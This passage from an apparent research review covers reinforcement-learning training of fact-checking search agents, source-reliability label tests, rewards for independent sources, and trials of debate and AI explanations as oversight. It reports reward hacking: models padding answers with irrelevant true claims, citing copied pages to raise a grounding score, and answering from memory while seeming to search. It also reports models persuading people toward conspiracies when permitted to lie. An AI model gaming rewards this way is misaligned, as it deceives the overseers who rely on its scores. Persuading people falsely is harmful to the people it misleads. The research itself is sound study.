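| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 16.9% | 17.6% | 19.0% | 22.8% | 46.3% |
| After imitating GPT-4o's checks | 16.3% | 17.6% | 19.9% | 23.8% | 44.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, evidence supplied | 19.2% | 18.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
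| After reinforcement learning with searches | 28.9% | 31.7% | 49.1% | 38.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 14.2% | 15.0% | 26.0% | 24.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.6% | 24.7% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 59.3% |

Training with searches worked best, and with it the small model beat GPT-4o on four of the five datasets. But verdicts improved much less than the overall scores. On FEVER, the share of answers with a correct verdict rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%. The share that also cited all the reference passages, with or without extra ones, rose from 47.2% to 55.9%. So most of the 30-point gain in the table came from no longer citing unnecessary passages. That makes answers easier to check, but it is a smaller achievement than finding evidence the model used to miss.

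The gains were also uneven across verdicts. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the Qwen model's success rate rose with training from 63.7% to 90.3% on claims with too little evidence, from 2.5% to 14.8% on contradicted claims, and from 2.1% to 11.4% on supported claims. But the scoring, like the reward, relaxes the evidence requirement for claims with too little evidence, so the overall score of 38.8% comes mostly from claims that don't require a complete set of citations.

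He and colleagues also tested removing parts of the reward. Without the evidence term, Qwen's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then fell. Without the validity weight, the share of its answers citing every reference passage dropped sharply after about 60 steps and only partly recovered. Partial rewards for evidence apparently did not stop the model from gradually learning shortcuts.

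Veri-R1 searches a fixed collection of text that its developers treat as trustworthy. The reward can therefore teach a model to find and cite the right passage, but nothing in training encourages it to check who wrote that passage.

### Separating memory from retrieved text

An agent can run a search and still answer from memory. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of Search-R1 and used a language model to judge whether the agent's reasoning depended on the available information. The judge found that it did not in 16.1% of cases overall and in 7.6% of cases where the answer was correct. An exact-match reward gives those correct answers full credit.

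SOAR makes the source of an answer visible. For each search query, the model also writes down what it remembers, without seeing the rest of its reasoning. It then receives the recollection and the search results as separate streams and declares which one it based its answer on. It earns extra reward if the answer matches the declared stream. The method cut the share of ungrounded reasoning to 4.1%, and average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 37.2% to 41.4%. Most of the reduction in ungrounded reasoning came from the separate streams, which lowered the share to 6.8% without the extra reward.

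Some of the improvement may come from how the judge counted grounded answers. It looked for support in the information given to the agent, which under SOAR may include the model's own recollections, so an answer from memory could count as grounded. SOAR also distinguishes only between memory and retrieved text, so an agent that repeated a false trade review would lose the reward for a correct answer but could still earn the one for declaring its source.

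### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Several groups have used the share of supported claims in a long answer as a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with VeriScore. They first had to cut its checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, because training needs a score for every attempt. Their full reward is

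R = S / (n + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

Here S is the number of supported claims and n is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ controls how much detail counts, and μ controls how much overall quality counts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different parts of this formula, then had GPT-4o compare the new answers with the original model's.

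| What the reward covered | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate answers, but GPT-4o rated them lowest. They were full of true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long and accurate account of immigration law. Rewarding overall quality fixed much of this problem, although no humans checked the final answers.

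Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding accuracy alone makes answers shorter, but in this comparison the answers became more detailed. One reason may be that the formula divides by n + 1, so an answer with a single, correct claim scores only 0.50, while an answer with 20 of its 25 claims supported scores 0.77.

When Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and rewarded only truthfulness, its answers lost detail, as expected. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On a harder benchmark, a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 15.3% of the time. The researchers then added a reward for covering a checklist of facts, which they built by sampling the original model's answers and verifying them against Wikipedia. Recall on the first benchmark rose to 68.1%, and 55.2% of claims were supported.

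The benefit also depends on the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* reports that training on a VeriScore reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's VeriScore from 61.5 to 68.0, but slightly lowered the scores of two small Qwen3 models. Training Llama to abstain when it was likely to be wrong cut its score to 24.2. VeriScore rewards coverage, so a model loses points for abstaining even when that is the honest choice.

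*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar reward to the reasoning before an answer. It scores the accuracy of each reasoning sentence against supplied evidence and adds the average to the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer reached through false steps then earns less than one reached through true steps. But a model could probably raise the average by adding true but irrelevant sentences, as Meta's model did in its answers.

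The Meta team and Li and colleagues trained models that could not search while answering. The models learned to be more careful about what they already knew, while separate software split and checked their answers. This can make answers more accurate without teaching a model to verify anything.

### When a reliability label changes the verdict

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability label to each source, which saves the model from investigating it. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how models use such labels. Their test, TrustSwap, gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's name and usually a label. The model returns a verdict and a confidence level, and indicates whether it needs to search further. The researchers then swap the "high" and "low" labels, change nothing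 else, and ask again. They count how often the verdict changes when the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap.

They used 1,584 claims from three datasets and tried two prompts with each. Swapping the labels changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models and 16% to 50% in Veri-R1. The table gives the results for AVeriTeC claims. A reversal is a switch between "supported" and "refuted", and the remaining changes are to or from "not enough information".

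| Model | Plain prompt: any change | Plain prompt: reversals | Rule in prompt: any change | Rule in prompt: reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | 20.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| Veri-R1 (3B) | 20.3% | 2.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |

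Su and colleagues found that Veri-R1 has the weakness, but they tested it with their own prompt instead of its usual pipeline, so their figures don't show how often the weakness would matter in practice.

One example claim is that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The evidence includes a statement that the church would admit only 240 people because of social distancing. A trained Qwen3 4B model called the claim supported, with 95% confidence. When the researchers raised the label on a Facebook page from "low" to "high", the model called the claim refuted, also with 95% confidence. The second verdict was correct, but the model should have reached it whatever the label, because the text already contradicted the claim.

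### What a label should be allowed to change

Su and colleagues judge the models by their own rule that the content of the evidence should decide the verdict, while the labels should adjust only the model's confidence and its decision to search further. They argue that labels may be wrong, out of date or under an attacker's control, and that a model's confidence and search requests can reflect doubts about a source. Both outputs did move in the intended direction, each in 49 of 50 comparisons, so the models were responding to what the labels meant.

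A rival rule is to abstain whenever only weak sources are available. The case for it is strongest when the evidence is only somebody's word. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a source that is right 95% of the time says it is true, the claim becomes 95% likely to be true. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the claim becomes only 60% likely, and a careful checker would want more evidence. Lowering a source's label can therefore justify a switch from "supported" to "not enough information", but not to "refuted" unless the source is wrong more often than right or the swap has also made an opposing source more credible. For the trained 4B model, 74% of reversals occurred where the swap had only lowered labels.

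Su and colleagues accept that the rival rule, which counts only reversals as errors, is defensible, and they report reversals separately. By their own rule, GRPO made the 8B model worse in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. By the rival rule, it made the model slightly better in five combinations and no different in the sixth. After training, the 8B model also answered "not enough information" for 26% of AVeriTeC claims, up from 16%, which gave it more opportunities to switch to or from that verdict.

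The choice of rule also affects the finding that stating the rule in the prompt doesn't help. The longer prompt told models not to let a label flip the verdict, but also to ask for more searching instead of giving a verdict when only low-trust sources were available. With this prompt, verdicts changed more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model, almost all of the changes involved abstaining, so it may have been following the second instruction. A prompt that stated only the rule would be a fairer test.

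Among the 311 training claims, every claim with a low-trust source was false, while supported claims and claims with too little evidence had only high-trust sources. A model could therefore have learned to treat a "low" label as a sign of falsehood, although the reward didn't refer to the labels. The results don't fit that explanation well, because it predicts more switches from "supported" to "refuted", and reversals at 8B mostly fell. Even so, the experiment can't show that GRPO would have the same effect with balanced data.

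### Training on swapped copies

Su and colleagues used a method they call *trust-swap augmentation* to make verdicts less dependent on source labels. They trained models on two copies of each claim with labelled sources, one with the original labels and one with the labels swapped. Both copies had the same correct verdict.

At 4 billion parameters, it reduced changed verdicts on AVeriTeC from 8.9% to 7.8% with the plain prompt, without reducing accuracy. That is about six fewer changes among 984 claims. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of dataset and prompt, and it also appeared when the researchers removed the labels instead of swapping them. But reversals, which usually count as errors under both rules, did not become less common.

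At 8 billion parameters, the rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, a difference well within chance. Su and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter for the larger model to keep training stable, so it may have learned less from the swapped copies. Swapping also breaks the link between low-trust sources and false claims in the training data, which alone could explain the improvement at 4 billion parameters. Training on balanced data without the paired copies would help test this.

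They also tried rewarding the desired behaviour directly, for example by giving points when confidence and search requests matched the reliability of the sources. In single trial runs this seemed to reduce label-driven changes, but the benefit disappeared when they repeated the training five times. Many results for trained search agents also come from a single run, so small gains should be read with similar caution.

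### Which expert habits have earned a reward

These experiments have rewarded some parts of a fact-checker's work much more directly than others.

| Habit | How training has rewarded it |
| --- | --- |
| Citing the evidence behind a verdict | Directly, in Veri-R1 |
| Declaring whether an answer comes from memory or a search | Directly, in SOAR |
| Admitting that the evidence is insufficient | Directly in Veri-R1, but without requiring a search |
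| Searching further when sources are weak | Directly in one of Su and colleagues' experiments, but the model only stated a wish to search |
| Claim decomposition | Veri-R1's prompt suggests it, but only the final answer earns points |
| Click restraint | At most through human preferences, in WebGPT |
| Lateral reading | Not at all as a separate step |

Click restraint is hard to learn in Veri-R1 because the search tool returns passages directly, so the model never chooses which result to open. Lateral reading is hard to learn from a collection that contains only trusted text, and TrustSwap's labels give the model the result of the investigation, so it doesn't have to investigate. Rewarding correct final answers could encourage either habit, but only if the training environment contained unreliable pages and information about their publishers.

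Recordings of fact-checkers at work could teach these habits more directly, but none of the experiments described here used them. WebGPT came closest. Its demonstrations included every search and click, but its contractors were answering everyday questions rather than investigating doubtful sources. Wineburg and McGrew's recordings would be a better match, but ten fact-checkers doing six tasks each would provide only 60 examples, a hundredth of what WebGPT used.

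A model trained by imitation may also learn to produce text that looks like a check without actually checking anything. He et al. suspect this happened to their models, which barely improved after imitating GPT-4o's worked examples. Recordings of experts might work better, but a small set would probably be most useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The Meta team found that a first round of imitation made later training more stable, and WebGPT improved well beyond its demonstrations once human preferences were used to choose its answers.

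## Training models to require independent sources

A reward for citing evidence, such as Veri-R1's, does not measure whether the cited passages depend on one another, so three pages that copied the same press release can look like three confirmations. To teach source triangulation, a reward has to count independent original sources instead of pages.

### Why copies add so little

The value of each extra source follows from Bayes' rule, which for three independent sources is:

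odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Here each L is how many times likelier a source is to report the claim if it is true than if it is false. A source that is right four times out of five has an L of 4 (0.8 / 0.2). If a claim starts at even odds, three such sources that gathered their information separately raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of them reprinted the third, they would have repeated it whether or not it was right, so the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent confirmations puts the chance of error at 1 in 65 when it is 1 in 5.

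Many reports fall between these extremes. Two reporters at the same press conference will both repeat the speaker's mistakes, but each may correct something the other misheard. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight such reports deserve when each is right 65% of the time. The table applies those weights to three agreeing reports from one source, starting from even odds.

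| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | Equivalent number of independent reports | Resulting odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.00 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 1.9 to 1 |

A checker can't always tell from reading two reports whether one copied the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time. The claim is 70% likely to be true if one report copied the other, and about 84.5% likely if they are independent. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the checker has to find out where the reports came from.

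### Where shared roots come from

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' copies would have been outside the sample. The researchers classified 150 of the matched pairs. In 52, both outlets ran the same news-agency story, and in 40, they had the same owner and shared material. Another 22 involved other licensed content, eight reproduced a press release, and one was an outlet republishing another's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

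Other kinds of dependence are harder to spot. In a citation loop, an encyclopedia entry includes an unsourced claim, a newspaper repeats it, and the entry then cites the newspaper, so each seems to support the other. Machine rewriting also hides copying. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models.

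Comparing names, dates and figures worked better, because the rewrites kept most of them while independent reporters usually add new ones. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised 11 of 63 pairs of ordinary news articles that shared a source, since journalists who rework an agency story tend to add their own details.

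To trace an evidence root, a checker asks where the information on each supporting page came from. Clues include a credit to a news agency, or an identical quotation or oddly specific figure that appears on several pages. The checker follows these back to whoever did the interview, measurement or count, then groups the pages by root, as with the two pages that quoted Cochrane's statement on masks.

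### How models count copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models to judge each claim based on invented news reports. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
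| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models accepted far more false claims when they saw copies, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report and none after three copies with the note, but it also rejected every true claim presented with three copies and the note. It was therefore not counting the three copies as one report, and seems to have taken the note as a warning against the story.

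Other experiments differ on how strong the effect is. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models needed distinct evidence to change their answers when they had only one or two documents, but treated repetition as consensus when they had more. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discounted exact repetitions. Verbatim copies are the easiest to notice, so this is only weak evidence that models would discount a reworded press release.

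The strongest recent models can do the arithmetic when given the inputs. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was and how much reports from the same source depended on each other. With no further instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the reports' errors were independent. On the open web, however, a model has to work out the dependence for itself.

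Software can also remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and gave phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. This cut the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for machine rewrites. The share was still 34% when the rewrites also contained extra, invented names and figures. The filter lowered the share of true claims accepted by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4, but by ten for Llama 3.2.

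### Four correct answers on different evidence

The most direct attempt to train for independence is by Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They illustrate the problem with four answers to the same question, all of which correctly say "1945". The first cites two independent sources, and the second cites three pages whose evidence comes from the same original source. The third ignores conflicting evidence that the search returned, and the fourth cites conflicting evidence as if it supported the answer. A reward based only on the final answer gives all four full marks, so a GRPO group made up of these four would provide no training signal.

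The Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG) method gives a judge the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations. The judge works through six layers and stops at the first failure. The table also shows where the judge stopped on 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All of these answers had already passed Yuanbao's own answer check.

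| Layer | Requirement | Label on failure | Real answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The main claim cites a retrieved page on the right topic | 1 | 23 |
| 2 | At least two cited pages support the claim | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Those pages have at least two evidence roots | 3 | 85 |
| 4 | The answer does not overlook a conflict between sources | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | If sources agree, the answer reports their scope accurately; if they conflict, it says which source takes which position | 5 | 25 |
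| 6 | If sources conflict, the answer weighs their authority, recency and consistency properly | 6 | 2 |
| – | No failure | 7 | 85 |

False corroboration was the most common failure, occurring in 33.2% of all answers and 37% of those that reached layer 3. Another 33.2% of all answers passed every layer. The questions were mainly in Chinese and came from one service, so the rate of false corroboration could be quite different elsewhere.

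Suppose an answer says that a regulator has approved a drug, and cites two news sites that reprinted the manufacturer's press release. It gets a 3. If it also cites the regulator's letter, it passes the source-independence layer, but it gets a 4 if it ignores a blog in the search results that denies the approval. It gets a 5 if it says only that "some sources disagree", and a 6 if it names both sources but prefers the blog, which is outdated. It can get a 7 by explaining why the letter is more authoritative and more recent or, when the evidence is too weak to settle a conflict, by saying so and naming what is missing.

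### The benchmark and the reward model

Real answers seldom reach the last layers, so they provide few examples for teaching a judge about conflicts. Zhao and colleagues therefore started from real questions and search results, added documents where they needed a copy, an independent source or a conflict, and rewrote the answers to fail or pass at chosen points. At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length found 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A judge could have used the same clues instead of reading the evidence, so the researchers reformatted the documents until the rule found none.

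They built 1,856 test cases this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the intended result on 1,718, and two other models then tried to reproduce each full sequence of judgements. Human experts removed 332 cases whose judgements they disputed and 226 that were too easy, which left 1,160. Both models had reproduced the full sequence in 692 of these, and only one had in the other 468.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, as the reward model, using 17,477 single-layer judgements from a separate set of questions. They first trained it to imitate correct judgements written by a larger Qwen model, including the reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning (GRPO). It gave exactly the right label on 38.3% of benchmark cases before training, 54.7% after imitation and 83.9% after both stages. Always choosing the most common label would score 22%. The best untrained model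 in the comparison, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6%, but it is 80 times larger and wrote over six times as much text per judgement. Size and output length matter here because training requires hundreds of thousands of judgements.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help the untrained models. Qwen3-32B improved greatly with reasoning enabled, but GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52.9% at medium reasoning effort to 41.6% at high.

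### Training on the grounding reward alone

Zhao and colleagues then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better-grounded answers. The reward was

R = (label − 1) / 6

so it ran from 0 to 1 and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The search results were fixed, and the model wrote only the final answer. After 200 training steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original and trained models on 512 questions. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

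| Label | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one source) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (one evidence root) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (conflict missed) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 (full pass) | 25 | 50 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that more answers reached the later layers, so the model had learned more than how to format a citation. But most of the rise in the average comes from citing at least two relevant pages. Among answers that passed the first two layers, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, and the share that failed on independence fell from 43% to 35%. The real improvement could be larger, because many of the trained model's answers in this group are to questions that the original model had failed at one of those layers, and those questions may be harder.

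The reward can also encourage padding. Suppose every relevant page in the search results copies one agency story. An answer that cites one of them gets label 2 and a reward of 0.17, while an answer that cites three gets label 3 and a reward of 0.33. An answer gets no extra reward for admitting that the three pages share a source. This incentive may partly explain why the number of answers with label 3 went up.

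Zhao and colleagues propose detecting gaming by comparing each score with the *honest ceiling*, the highest score a truthful answer could get from the same search results. If all the support comes from one root, that ceiling is 3. A higher score means either that the judge made a mistake or that the model has learned to pass off copies as independent sources. The researchers describe this check but report no result for it, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from gaming.

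Keeping the search results fixed made it easier to isolate the effect on answers, but it also meant the model never had to look for a second independent source. A fact-checker who finds ten copies of one report would search again. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use the evidence it has more carefully, but not that it has learned to triangulate. No people graded the final answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements were not entirely independent of the researchers' standard because it had helped screen the benchmark. The researchers also didn't measure whether the trained model's answers were correct more often.

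Other methods train related skills. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains models to keep the same confidence when a report comes back second-hand and to update after a new observation, but it tells them which reports are second-hand. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards search agents for correct citations that link the steps of an answer. If each page supplies a different step, the pages don't confirm one another, and one false page can make the answer wrong.

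### Conflicts, authority and recency

When independent sources disagree, a checker must decide which to believe. According to Zhao and colleagues, *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) tests whether models respond appropriately to different kinds of conflict in real search results, and *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests how they judge a source's authority. Neither scores the independence of the evidence. A prompt can specify independence, as one did in *DRNoise*, but there "independent" meant only that the designers had built two routes to the answer.

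*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested separately whether 13 models could identify the more reliable of two sources and whether this affected which one they believed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time and always switched its choice to match the better record. Changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4 and 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. These conflicts had no correct answer, so a small shift isn't necessarily an error, but it suggests that a model can give great weight to a source's track record and little to whether two witnesses saw the event separately.

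Instructions can change how much weight models give to a source's record. When two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters had an organised list of the reports, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of a source's record by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 points in the other.

CSEG's last layer ranks official regulatory documents above independent research, then established media, company statements and personal blogs. It also generally prefers newer information on fast-changing topics. These are sensible defaults, but the best source depends on the claim. A company's statement, for example, is excellent evidence of what the company said but poor evidence that its product is safe. The importance of recency also varies. Cochrane's 2024 decision supersedes its 2023 request to reword the mask review, but a newer blog post about the review does not supersede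 the trials. Su and colleagues found that swapping reliability labels changed verdicts, which suggests that a model that learns to trust a label can make the wrong choice in such cases.

### When one document is enough

The main objection to requiring two sources is that a single primary document can settle some questions. To find out what a law says, a checker should read the law, and two newspaper summaries would add little. One record that is right 99% of the time moves even odds to 99 to 1, further than three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Under CSEG, an answer that cites only the law would still get a 2, because authority counts only when sources conflict.

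A strict rule can reject many true claims while still accepting many false ones. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims came from a single source, and a rule requiring two separate groups of reports rejected all of them but accepted 57% of the false claims that had ten copies. The copy detector had an 8% chance of missing each copy, so the chance that at least one looked like a new source was 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57. Counting each source only once can also discard useful evidence. When Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol that instruction, both followed it exactly, and their probabilities became less accurate in cases where reports from one source contained independent errors.

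Independence doesn't guarantee truth either. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for deciding which claims a group of AI agents should store. Rules that checked for independent support blocked every verbatim copy of a false claim, but accepted 72% of reworded copies and 90% of false claims that a second source had stated independently. Even a rule given complete information about who had copied whom accepted 95% of the independently stated false claims.

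A better reward would make the number of sources depend on the claim. It could, for example, give credit for finding the right primary document. *ToE* (2026) does this in a small way by giving its search agent a bonus for reaching an authoritative source. The model would still have to check that the document is genuine and answers the question. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians, for instance, searched a court filing for a name it didn't contain. A second independent source is worth requiring when a claim rests on someone's word, or when the document shows only what its author said.

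## Trials of verification methods as a way to oversee AI answers

A model trained to look for independent sources will still get some answers wrong, and a person or another model has to notice those errors. To test methods of oversight, researchers give overseers claims that the researchers already know to be true or false, vary the help the overseers receive, and count the overseers' mistakes.

### What the trials measure

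An overseer can have high overall accuracy without catching any of a model's errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, an overseer who approves every answer is also right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report accuracy on true and false claims separately. Some subtract the share of false claims that people believe from the share of true claims they believe, and call the difference *discernment*.

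*Over-reliance* means following AI help when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by comparing people's accuracy with and without AI help on the claims the AI got wrong.

*Calibration* is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − o)²

Here n is the number of judgements, c is a person's confidence in a judgement, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong judgement made with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The time a check takes also matters, because a careful check is little use if nobody has time to run it.

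### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of help for people judging whether claims were true. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. The claims came from a set that people had written to fool readers, and half were true. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim and explained whether it was true. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

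Without help, people were 59% accurate. Those who read the paragraphs were 73% accurate and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those who read ChatGPT's explanation were 74% accurate and took 1 minute. The explanation no longer seems the better choice when the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
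| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |

People with the explanation did slightly worse than if they had copied ChatGPT's verdict. When they rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, which leaves readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

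Having ChatGPT explain both sides reduced over-reliance, but its argument for the wrong side could be convincing. Its explanation supporting a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre wrongly ranked him third in career wins, when he ranks fifth. Even with the Wikipedia paragraphs, people's accuracy was close to chance on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, perhaps because those claims were harder.

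If the accuracies in the table held for other models, people would be more accurate overall with explanations than with paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Explanations therefore look more useful as models improve, even though people who rely on them catch fewer of the model's remaining errors than people who use paragraphs.

Newer models can still be persuasive when they are wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models changed average belief substantially in both directions, and people rated the models arguing for the conspiracy as more informative. The researchers had told the models that they could lie, so the result shows what models are capable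 of rather than their usual behavior. Later corrections reversed the effect.

### AI fact-checks of news headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023, later published in *PNAS*) tested whether AI fact-checks help people judge news. In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Participants saw the headlines with no fact-check, one written by people, or one from ChatGPT 3.5. Some could choose whether to open the ChatGPT fact-checks.

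ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. But it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It labeled four as false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13.

The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, though this difference could be due to chance. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer rose by 9.1 points. Readers may have taken a phrase such as "it is possible that" as partial support. The 9.1-point rise is based on only two headlines, so it needs to be replicated.

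The human fact-checks in the trial helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, most of which ChatGPT had failed to confirm, so the trial doesn't show that people distrust fact-checks because a machine wrote them. A model that could search for recent news would probably do better.

### Debates about factual claims

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In theory, each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, whereas only the judge challenges a consultant.

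*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier trials. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that, in the same situation, debates between stronger models also helped weaker model judges. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently work better than letting the judges answer directly. Fact-checking on the open web is closer to this second situation, because the judge can usually open the sources too.

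Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. They chose 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. The judges could ask questions over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes.

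Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Judges were also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335. Neither score is good, since always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics.

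The consultancy results resemble those for ChatGPT's explanations. Across the paper's subgroups combined, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The consultant was wrong about half the time by design, so consultancy looks less reliable here than an ordinary chatbot would. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be about 79% accurate, which is higher than their accuracy after a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong or may be trying to mislead.

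Carro and colleagues found a larger gain in their own trial, but from a lower starting point. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten unfamiliar technologies, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final figure a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges may have ended up little better than guessing.

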